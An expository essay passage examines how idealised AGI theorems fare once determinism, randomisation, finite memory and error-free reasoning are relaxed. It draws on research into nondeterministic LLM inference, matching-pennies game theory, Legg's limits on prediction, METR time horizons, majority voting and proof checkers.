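A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoder then picks one, usually using a pseudo-random number generator. The generator is an ordinary program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a stream of numbers that look random. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, and the generator produces 0.72. "Cat" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6 and "dog" those from 0.6 to 0.9, so the decoder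 picks "dog". With the same seed, it will pick "dog" every time.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the output as Y = D(P, R), where P is the model's probabilities, R is the state of the random number generator and D is the decoding procedure. Fixing P and R fixes Y if the numerical hardware and software also stay the same. A model that samples its words is therefore deterministic in Alexander's sense if the seed counts as an input. They add that a seed controls much less in an agent that uses tools, because a web page can change between two runs even when the seed doesn't. But a changed page is a new input, so the agent can respond differently to it and still be deterministic.

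### Why identical prompts get different answers

Developers can also set a model's *temperature* to zero, which makes the decoder always pick the most likely token and removes the need for random numbers. The answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

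The variation starts with rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The result therefore depends on the order of addition, which on a typical server depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

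The server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling. Its answers to the same request can still vary, and this looks random to each user because they cannot see the other users' requests. Many engineers had blamed the variation on processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

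The lab fixed this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with an improved kernel.

Later work has reduced the throughput lost to enforcing determinism, but has also shown how easily determinism fails. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled shapes, which lets the server keep its fast kernels and achieve 15% to 324% higher throughput than the batch-invariant method. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes differences in output that arise even when a server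 handles one request at a time, because it sometimes reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving systems. Every configuration they tried with a small Gemma model still produced mismatches. They then built a serving system with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. AI-written code can reintroduce the fault. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found that 19 of 83 kernels written by AI agents gave results that depended on the rest of the batch.

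Engineers can make a system deterministic if they accept slower speed and take more care. A theorist who assumes determinism ignores the slowdown and extra work, as someone who assumes a smooth plane ignores the work of polishing it.

### What coin tosses do to the theorems

A machine that takes bits from a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, has no seed that anyone could record in advance. Alexander's results about knowledge mostly survive this too. Imagine an AGI that tosses a fair coin as it works and, when told to list everything it knows, produces one particular complete list more than half the time. A deterministic program can produce the same list:

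1. The program goes through every finite series of coin tosses and works out what the AGI would list after each.
2. It writes down a sentence once the series that lead to that sentence have a combined probability of more than one half.
3. Every sentence on the AGI's usual list passes this test. Any other sentence fails, because the AGI lists it only when it departs from the usual list, which happens less than half the time.

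Coin tosses do not let an AGI reliably know anything that a deterministic machine could not. Reinhardt's limit on self-knowledge still applies, because it concerns which lists a program can produce. If no single list appears in more than half of the runs, "what the AGI knows" has no settled meaning, and a theorist has to consider each run separately.

Under the creation theorem, a parent outranks a child whose code and truthfulness it knows. Alexander extends this to a parent X that picks its child at random from a finite list of programs, Y₁ to Yₖ. X knows the list but not which program it has picked. Alexander argues that if X knows the child is truthful, it must know that every program on the list is truthful, because the child could be any of them. By the original theorem, X then outranks every program on the list, including the child.

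The extension removes very little of the idealisation. X no longer needs to know which program it made, but it still has to know every candidate's code and know that each candidate is truthful. Training a neural network from a random 64-bit seed, with everything else fixed, fits the description in principle, because the result is one of at most 2⁶⁴ programs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. But X would have to know that none of these seeds leads to a system that ever asserts a mathematical falsehood.

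The step from "the child is truthful" to "all the candidates are truthful" can also fail if X learns something after the draw. Suppose there are two candidates, and X is unsure whether the second, Y₂, is truthful. An inspector whom X trusts examines the child and reports that it is truthful, without revealing which candidate it is. X now knows that its child is truthful but still doesn't know whether Y₂ is, so the proof fails. Alexander could reasonably call the inspector outside help, which the theorem excludes.

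It matters less that the list is finite. The argument about everything a child might later experience also applies to an infinite list of candidates, if a program can generate the list and X knows that all the candidates are truthful.

### Matching pennies

Determinism matters far more when an agent has an opponent. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If one player is deterministic, an opponent with a copy of its code and inputs can run the copy to predict its choice and then make the winning choice. The deterministic player loses every round. A player that tosses a fair coin wins about half the rounds, whatever the opponent does, because the opponent can't use the code to predict the toss.

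*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two deterministic players who know each other's code and have unlimited computing power. They cannot both predict correctly in a game where each chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will foresee this and choose tails, but then the first will foresee that and choose tails as well. If each tries to run the other's program, neither finishes.

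Reflective oracles remove the contradiction by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that use such an oracle to choose their actions play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents strategies that get close to an equilibrium even if the players do not know the game at the start. These strategies, like AIXI's actions, are limit-computable.

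The outcome of such games depends on whether the opponent can predict the choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. An opponent gains nothing by learning these probabilities, but wins every time if they can predict the robot's random number generator.

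A deterministic player with a secret seed may therefore be safe, but only from opponents with limited computing power. Each round of matching pennies reveals one choice, which rules out about half of the remaining seeds. An opponent that could check every possible 64-bit seed would have only one or two left after 64 rounds, and would win almost every round from then on. Alexander's agents have unlimited time, so no seed of fixed length would protect them for long. But a real player can use a longer seed that nobody has the computing power to find. The effect of assuming determinism here depends on whether the theorist also assumes unlimited computing.

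### Why a lone agent can do without a coin

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) sets out the standard argument that an agent acting alone gains nothing by choosing at random. If one action has an expected value of 7 and another 4, tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5.5. No other mixture can exceed 7, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The argument also covers an agent that is uncertain about its environment, as long as it can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

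The argument against randomising assumes that how the agent chooses doesn't affect the situation it faces. This assumption fails if an opponent has read the agent's code. Playing heads then has a different value depending on whether the opponent could predict it or a coin toss produced it. Without such an opponent, the argument also applies to games. Someone who thinks a rival is even slightly more likely to play rock should play paper every time, not randomise.

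Being predictable can even be an advantage. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she agrees and the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, but the robot can also keep the money. If Alice has no way to check what the robot will do, she refuses. If she can pay $2,000 to find out exactly what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which both sides do better than if she had refused. If she can find out only the robot's probabilities, Bob has a reason to lower its chance of cooperating to just over 5/6. Alice's expected gain from lending is then too small to cover the $2,000, so she refuses again, and both sides miss out on the gains because the robot can act at random.

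### Whether language models can randomise

A model that samples every token can still fail to randomise as equilibrium requires. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies in which one player has a larger prize for matching on a particular option. At equilibrium, this player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent's prizes have not changed and the opponent could exploit any other odds. When the prize was eight times the basic amount, the models chose the high-prize option at least 95% of the time after reasoning. People in an earlier experiment had done so 96% of the time.

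The models' reasoning often included the right odds. The reasoning of one model included the conclusion that it should toss a coin, but continued "But since I have to pick one", and the model chose the high-prize option. When Foster gave the models unequal probabilities to use, four of the six chose the more likely option every time. Randomness in a model's choice of words evidently does not always make its decisions random.

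With a random number tool, the models matched the stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows, which largely solved the second problem. In the game itself, however, some models often didn't use the tool. An opponent who had studied a model's past choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium amount against four of the six models. A tool may not be essential, though. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has a model write a random string and derive its choice from it, and reports that a model using this method held its own at rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns.

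### Finite memory

The assumption of computability allows for machines more powerful than any real computer. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. Without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and start repeating itself, which takes a 3-bit machine at most eight steps. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and need never repeat itself. Anything proved impossible for all Turing machines is therefore impossible for an ordinary computer too, but an ordinary computer may not have enough memory for some tasks that a Turing machine can do.

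In practice this limit is remote, since a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states. But it can still change why a machine fails. No Turing machine can decide every sentence of arithmetic, even with unlimited memory, whereas a laptop fails at the same task because most sentences are too long to store.

Allowing uncomputable agents would be a bigger problem for Alexander's theory. His proof that parents outrank their children begins with a program that outputs everything on the child's list, and there might be no such program for an uncomputable child. But nobody has built an uncomputable machine, so this gives little reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real machines.

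Finite memory also creates an exception to the rule that lone agents don't need to randomise. In Icard's example, an agent watches a series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the agent's memory can hold only its current guess. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but either coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses the method is hardly better than chance. A randomising agent can instead switch to 90% after a tail and return to 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees a head. It stays right about 77% of the time, however long the series.

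An agent with unlimited memory could count the tails and would soon be almost certain. The assumption of determinism is therefore harmless for a lone agent with unlimited memory, but it can understate how well an agent with a small memory could do.

### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Some limits remain even with unlimited memory. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Given any computable predictor, Legg runs it and writes down the opposite of each guess, producing a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong.

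A predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if the counts are tied. The counts are tied before the first bit, so it guesses 0, and the sequence begins with 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the next bit is 0. The counts are tied again, and the pattern repeats.

| Predictor | Its first eight guesses | The sequence built against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the more common bit, or 0 if tied | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
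| Repeat the bit from two places back, or guess 0 if there is none | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

The first sequence is very easy to continue, and the second predictor gets it right from the second bit onwards, but that predictor fails completely on 11001100. A third predictor could learn both sequences, but another sequence would defeat it. The construction is a game of matching pennies against an opponent who knows the predictor's code. As in that game, a predictor that tosses coins can be held to a success rate of about half, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

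Legg uses this construction to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. The program that generates the adversarial sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, which might take 100 bits. If the predictor can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate, then the program for the adversarial sequence, which the predictor cannot learn, must be longer than a million bits. The predictor must therefore be longer than 999,900 bits.

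No short program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, although it can learn some very complex ones. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable.

Legg also proves that, above a certain level of complexity, a given consistent set of axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular program is such a predictor. He puts the level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Language models were developed largely through experiment, although their developers were not trying to prove anything of this kind.

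### Which limits reach real systems

The construction against a single predictor works on real systems. Anyone with a copy of a language model that runs deterministically can write a text that it always mispredicts, by choosing at each step a token other than the one the model ranks as most likely. This takes little more computation than running the model normally. Most of the text would be gibberish, and ordinary writers do not choose their words to defeat a particular model, so the weakness matters mainly where there is an adversary.

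The theorem about complexity matters much less in practice, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are almost impossible to generate. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces each nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The predictor does this by trying out all short programs. Any program that generates a sequence this predictor can't learn must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many bits. If the 100th bit were one of them, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to produce it. People are unlikely to collect data from such a process, so the theorem doesn't explain why the best language models are so large. A short predictor could in principle learn any sequence that a real computer can generate, but it would need an impossible amount of computing power.

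A version of the theorem with limited resources is more relevant. Legg notes that the proof still works if complexity includes running time or memory, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra time or memory. A predictor that can learn everything generated within some limit on these resources must itself use roughly that much or more, as AIXItl does. Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, which have to predict the effects of their actions. An agent whose environment includes rivals with slightly more computing power than its own has no guarantee of ever learning to predict them.

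## What changes when agents tire and make mistakes

Alexander's AGI, told to list everything it knows, continues forever without making a mistake. If it stops early, everything on the list is still true, but many consequences are missing. A single mistake can do far more damage, because an agent that knows everything that follows from its knowledge may then count every sentence as knowledge.

### A list that stops

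Suppose an AGI lists a thousand sentences a second for a century and then stops, having listed about 3 × 10¹² sentences. Any finite list is computable, so there is no longer a difference between computably enumerable and computable knowledge. Alexander's main reason for preferring a list to yes-or-no answers depends on that difference, so it no longer applies.

Most of the four axioms of knowledge fail too. E1 fails because there are infinitely many logically valid sentences. E4 fails because an AGI that lists "1 + 1 = 2" must also list "I know that 1 + 1 = 2", then "I know that I know that 1 + 1 = 2", and so on without end. E2 would usually fail because the AGI would probably stop before combining everything on its list. Only E3, truthfulness, is certain to hold, because cutting a list short cannot make anything on it false.

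A deadline also makes the order of the list important. One AGI might spend the century on 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on, while another works through theorems about primes. Given unlimited time they might list the same sentences, but after a century their lists would have none in common. Alexander idealises partly to remove this kind of arbitrariness.

The theorem about one AGI building another holds up better. The parent needs only a few steps of reasoning, not full deductive closure, to conclude that a program listing the child's knowledge is an ordinal notation. The parent still outranks the child if it lists this conclusion before it stops.

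### One slip

Now let the AGI run forever, but suppose that it accepts 2 + 2 = 5. It also knows from the axioms of arithmetic that 2 + 2 is not 5. Take any other sentence, such as "7 is even":

1. Since 2 + 2 = 5, it is true that either 2 + 2 = 5 or 7 is even.
2. But 2 + 2 is not 5, so 7 is even.

The same two steps lead to any sentence at all, so an agent with deductive closure now "knows" every sentence and its negation.

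This makes a perfect agent very different from a nearly perfect one. Suppose each new sentence independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a slip that contradicts the axioms. At a thousand sentences a second, the first slip comes after about 32 years on average. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, it comes after about 32,000 years. Either way, an agent that never stops will almost certainly slip, and its complete list will contain every sentence. The list contains only truths if the error rate is exactly zero. The result at zero error is therefore not the limit of the results at ever smaller error rates. Norton described this kind of failure in physics.

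The error rate matters again when agents have a deadline. Over a century, the thousandfold reduction in the error rate cuts the chance of any slip from 96% to 0.3%. Assuming perfect accuracy is therefore less harmful once the model drops unlimited time, and a theorist who relaxed only one of the two assumptions could be misled.

Some mistakes do not cause a collapse. If the AGI misprints a sentence but never reasons from it, the list has one false entry. An AGI can also reason forever from a falsehood that its other knowledge cannot refute. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute the false claim that it is inconsistent. An agent that accepted this claim along with the axioms would list some falsehoods but never derive a contradiction.

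### Containing the damage

*Paraconsistent* logics reject the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Many of them do so by giving up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which blocks the second step above. This is a drawback, because people use that inference all the time. For example, if the keys are in the coat or on the table, and they aren't in the coat, people conclude that they are on the table.

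Even then, paraconsistent logic would not stop this particular mistake from spreading, because ordinary arithmetic can spread it without the rule that paraconsistent logic rejects. If 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5, since 2 + 2 is also 4. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any whole number n gives 0 = n. Every whole number then equals zero, so every equation between whole numbers is true.

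Limiting how many steps an agent can reason doesn't stop the error from spreading either, because the agent can reach "7 is even" in only two steps. It helps more if the agent doesn't draw every conclusion it could. Wang's system NARS, for example, combines beliefs only if they share a term, so it can't use a contradiction about sums to draw conclusions about swans.

People usually correct mistakes by retracting them, but Alexander's definition does not allow retraction. A theorist could let the AGI cross sentences out, and count a sentence as known if the AGI lists it and never permanently crosses it out. But then nobody could tell which entries were final. If the AGI changes its mind about each sentence only finitely often, the set of known sentences is limit-computable, but it may not be computably enumerable. Reinhardt's theorem and the proof that parents outrank their children both rely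 on a program that lists exactly what a machine knows, and such a program may not exist for a machine that corrects itself.

### Why an agent needs to say "I don't know"

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) ask whether a general reasoner could avoid all mistakes. They define *consistent reasoning* as answering a problem correctly however it is worded. They prove that an AI that attempts this and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, even on basic arithmetic and with unlimited memory and time.

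In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose how long each treatment lasts to minimise the total time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the best choice is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same total time.

A sentence can describe a rate by giving a program that prints better and better approximations to it. Suppose both programs have printed 0.5000 so far. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the billionth digit. An AI that has to answer must stop reading at some point, and roughly speaking, someone who has its code can exploit this:

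1. They write programs for the two rates that run a copy of the AI on this very question.
2. Until the copy answers, both programs print the same digits.
3. If the copy recommends the second treatment, the programs make the first rate slightly higher from then on. If it recommends anything else, they make the second rate higher. The answer is now wrong.

The result is a paradox because a specialised program can solve every problem in the collection if each has only one wording. Only the problem with equal rates has more than one right answer, so the program can store the sentence that describes it. For any other problem, the program reads digits until the rates differ. If every wording is allowed, infinitely many sentences describe the problem with equal rates, and no program can recognise them all.

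Checking the answers afterwards does not solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting the AI's mistakes is harder than solving the original problems. Even a checker that uses randomness cannot be right with a probability above one half on every input.

The proposed solution is an AI that thinks for at most M minutes, then either gives an answer with a proof or says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and if a problem has only one right answer, the AI finds it when M is large enough. No program can avoid the need for a time limit by immediately recognising which questions it will never be able to answer.

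Alexander's list has the same structure. As M grows, the AI answers more questions and never has to withdraw an answer, so the questions it can answer form a computably enumerable set. An AGI that lists its knowledge can avoid error by leaving out any sentence it is unsure of. But if it were commanded to answer yes or no to every question about whether a program stops, it would have to disobey or make mistakes. An AGI therefore cannot both obey every command and never make mistakes unless the commands are limited in some way.

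Bastounis and colleagues claim that the paradox applies to any AGI, since a general intelligence has to accept questions of any length. They argue that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a string of any length, so a machine that matched human abilities could not have a maximum input length. This is a reasonable argument about an idealised AGI, but it gives little idea of how often a real one would fail. The sentences in the proof contain the code that the AI uses for arithmetic, plus up to about 3,300 characters, and few people would ask such a question except to defeat the AI. Bastounis and colleagues also show ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solving one of the dosage problems and failing another. Those chatbots made many simpler mistakes, so their failure on a dosage problem is weak evidence that the theorem matters in practice.

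### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail, then it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. For a 50% chance of completing a million steps, its error rate must be no more than about 0.7 per million steps. Repairing an error before it makes the task fail helps as much as avoiding it, so an agent that repairs half of its errors completes 100 steps about 61% of the time.

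METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord thought this suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

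Humans did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict less than 1%. Ord noted that this could mean people were better at correcting themselves, but that it could also come from pooling the results of people with different abilities.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the formula

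S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The value of k has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect when work must be reliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the longest task that a model with this horizon could do at higher success rates.

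| Success rate required | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

On tasks longer than the horizon, a falling failure rate implies a higher chance of success than a constant one, about 20% rather than 6% at 48 hours. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

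Even the 50% horizons have become hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the estimate of how fast horizons double was robust, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty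 and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks, and describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so the figure doesn't show that a model can work for 12 hours without tiring. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its horizons therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could recite prime numbers forever without a mistake, as in Alexander's example.

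### Whether agents tire

A falling failure rate would suggest that agents become more reliable as they work, rather than tiring. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves like METR's cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 1% chance. At first the average is 5.5% per minute. After half an hour, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is about 1.5%, even though the rate within each task never changed.

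METR's data contain this kind of variation. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ruiqi Zhao tested the effect of task length directly. Qwen3-8B had to start from a number and repeatedly multiply and add, using numbers from two lists. It did each of 100 problems eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Those steps were identical, so the longer task had made them harder. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect at 48 and 96 steps.

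Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. Zhao also found that in some problems errors built up faster in the second half of a run than in the first. When the model was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. This somewhat resembles fatigue followed by rest, but the likely cause is the growing amount of text the model has to track, not tedium.

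Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models a simple, repetitive task along with the plan and the information they needed. They then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. The models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, and larger models still showed this effect. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

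These experiments undermine the assumption that errors compound at a fixed rate per step, because a model's accuracy on a single step depends on how long the task is and on what has already gone wrong. However, the experiments cover only simple, artificial tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's data from repeated runs and found no sign that failure rates fall within tasks, but this result depends on the assumption that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. It is still unclear whether agents tire during realistic work.

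### Splitting and voting

If a fresh start restores accuracy, a designer can start every step afresh. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The system gave each move to a separate agent, asked for several answers and took a vote. It completed the puzzle without an error.

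Voting works because independent errors rarely agree. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and the system keeps sampling answers until one leads by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same move, the odds against choosing the right move are (1/99)^k.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
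| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a million | 34% |
| 4 votes | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about four answers per step, so a fairly reliable model can become an extremely reliable system with moderate extra computation. The system would still eventually fail on an endless task unless the required lead kept growing.

The calculation fails if errors are not independent. If a model gets a move wrong more often than right, more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. In the experiment, a few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest. The system reduced such shared errors by discarding answers with warning signs, a method its designers called red-flagging. The Tower of Hanoi also has a known solution that divides into tiny steps, which is rarely true of research or management.

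### Proof checkers and truthfulness

In mathematics, a proof checker can catch an error even if every vote is wrong. A language model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks each step against fixed rules. The model can fail any number of times, as long as the system keeps only the proofs that pass. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked.

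A system that lists exactly the theorems whose proofs pass the checker comes close, within mathematics, to Alexander's truthful knower. Everything on the list is true if the axioms are true and the checker and computer work correctly. If the system also searched through all possible proofs in order and never stopped, it would eventually list every consequence of its axioms. When it has not found a proof in the time available, it can answer "I don't know", as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

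Like Alexander's machine that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the system would prove only truths but could not prove that it does so. A designer could add an axiom stating that the original axioms prove only truths, but the system could not then prove the same of the larger set of axioms.

A hardware fault could still make the system accept a false theorem, and the contradiction could spread through later proofs that relied on it. But people can recheck the stored proofs on a different computer and remove any that fail. This process is a better model of how real systems could approach truthfulness than an agent with a tiny error rate and no way to retract anything.

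The checker guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved. If somebody translates a question into Lean incorrectly, the system may give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The model's ordinary English answers do not go through the checker. This matters less for Alexander's theorems, which concern only what an AGI lists in a formal language, than for people who want reliable answers about medicine or politics.

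Many valuable tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer can ask several models to vote on such a design, but the vote will not correct poor judgement that the models share.
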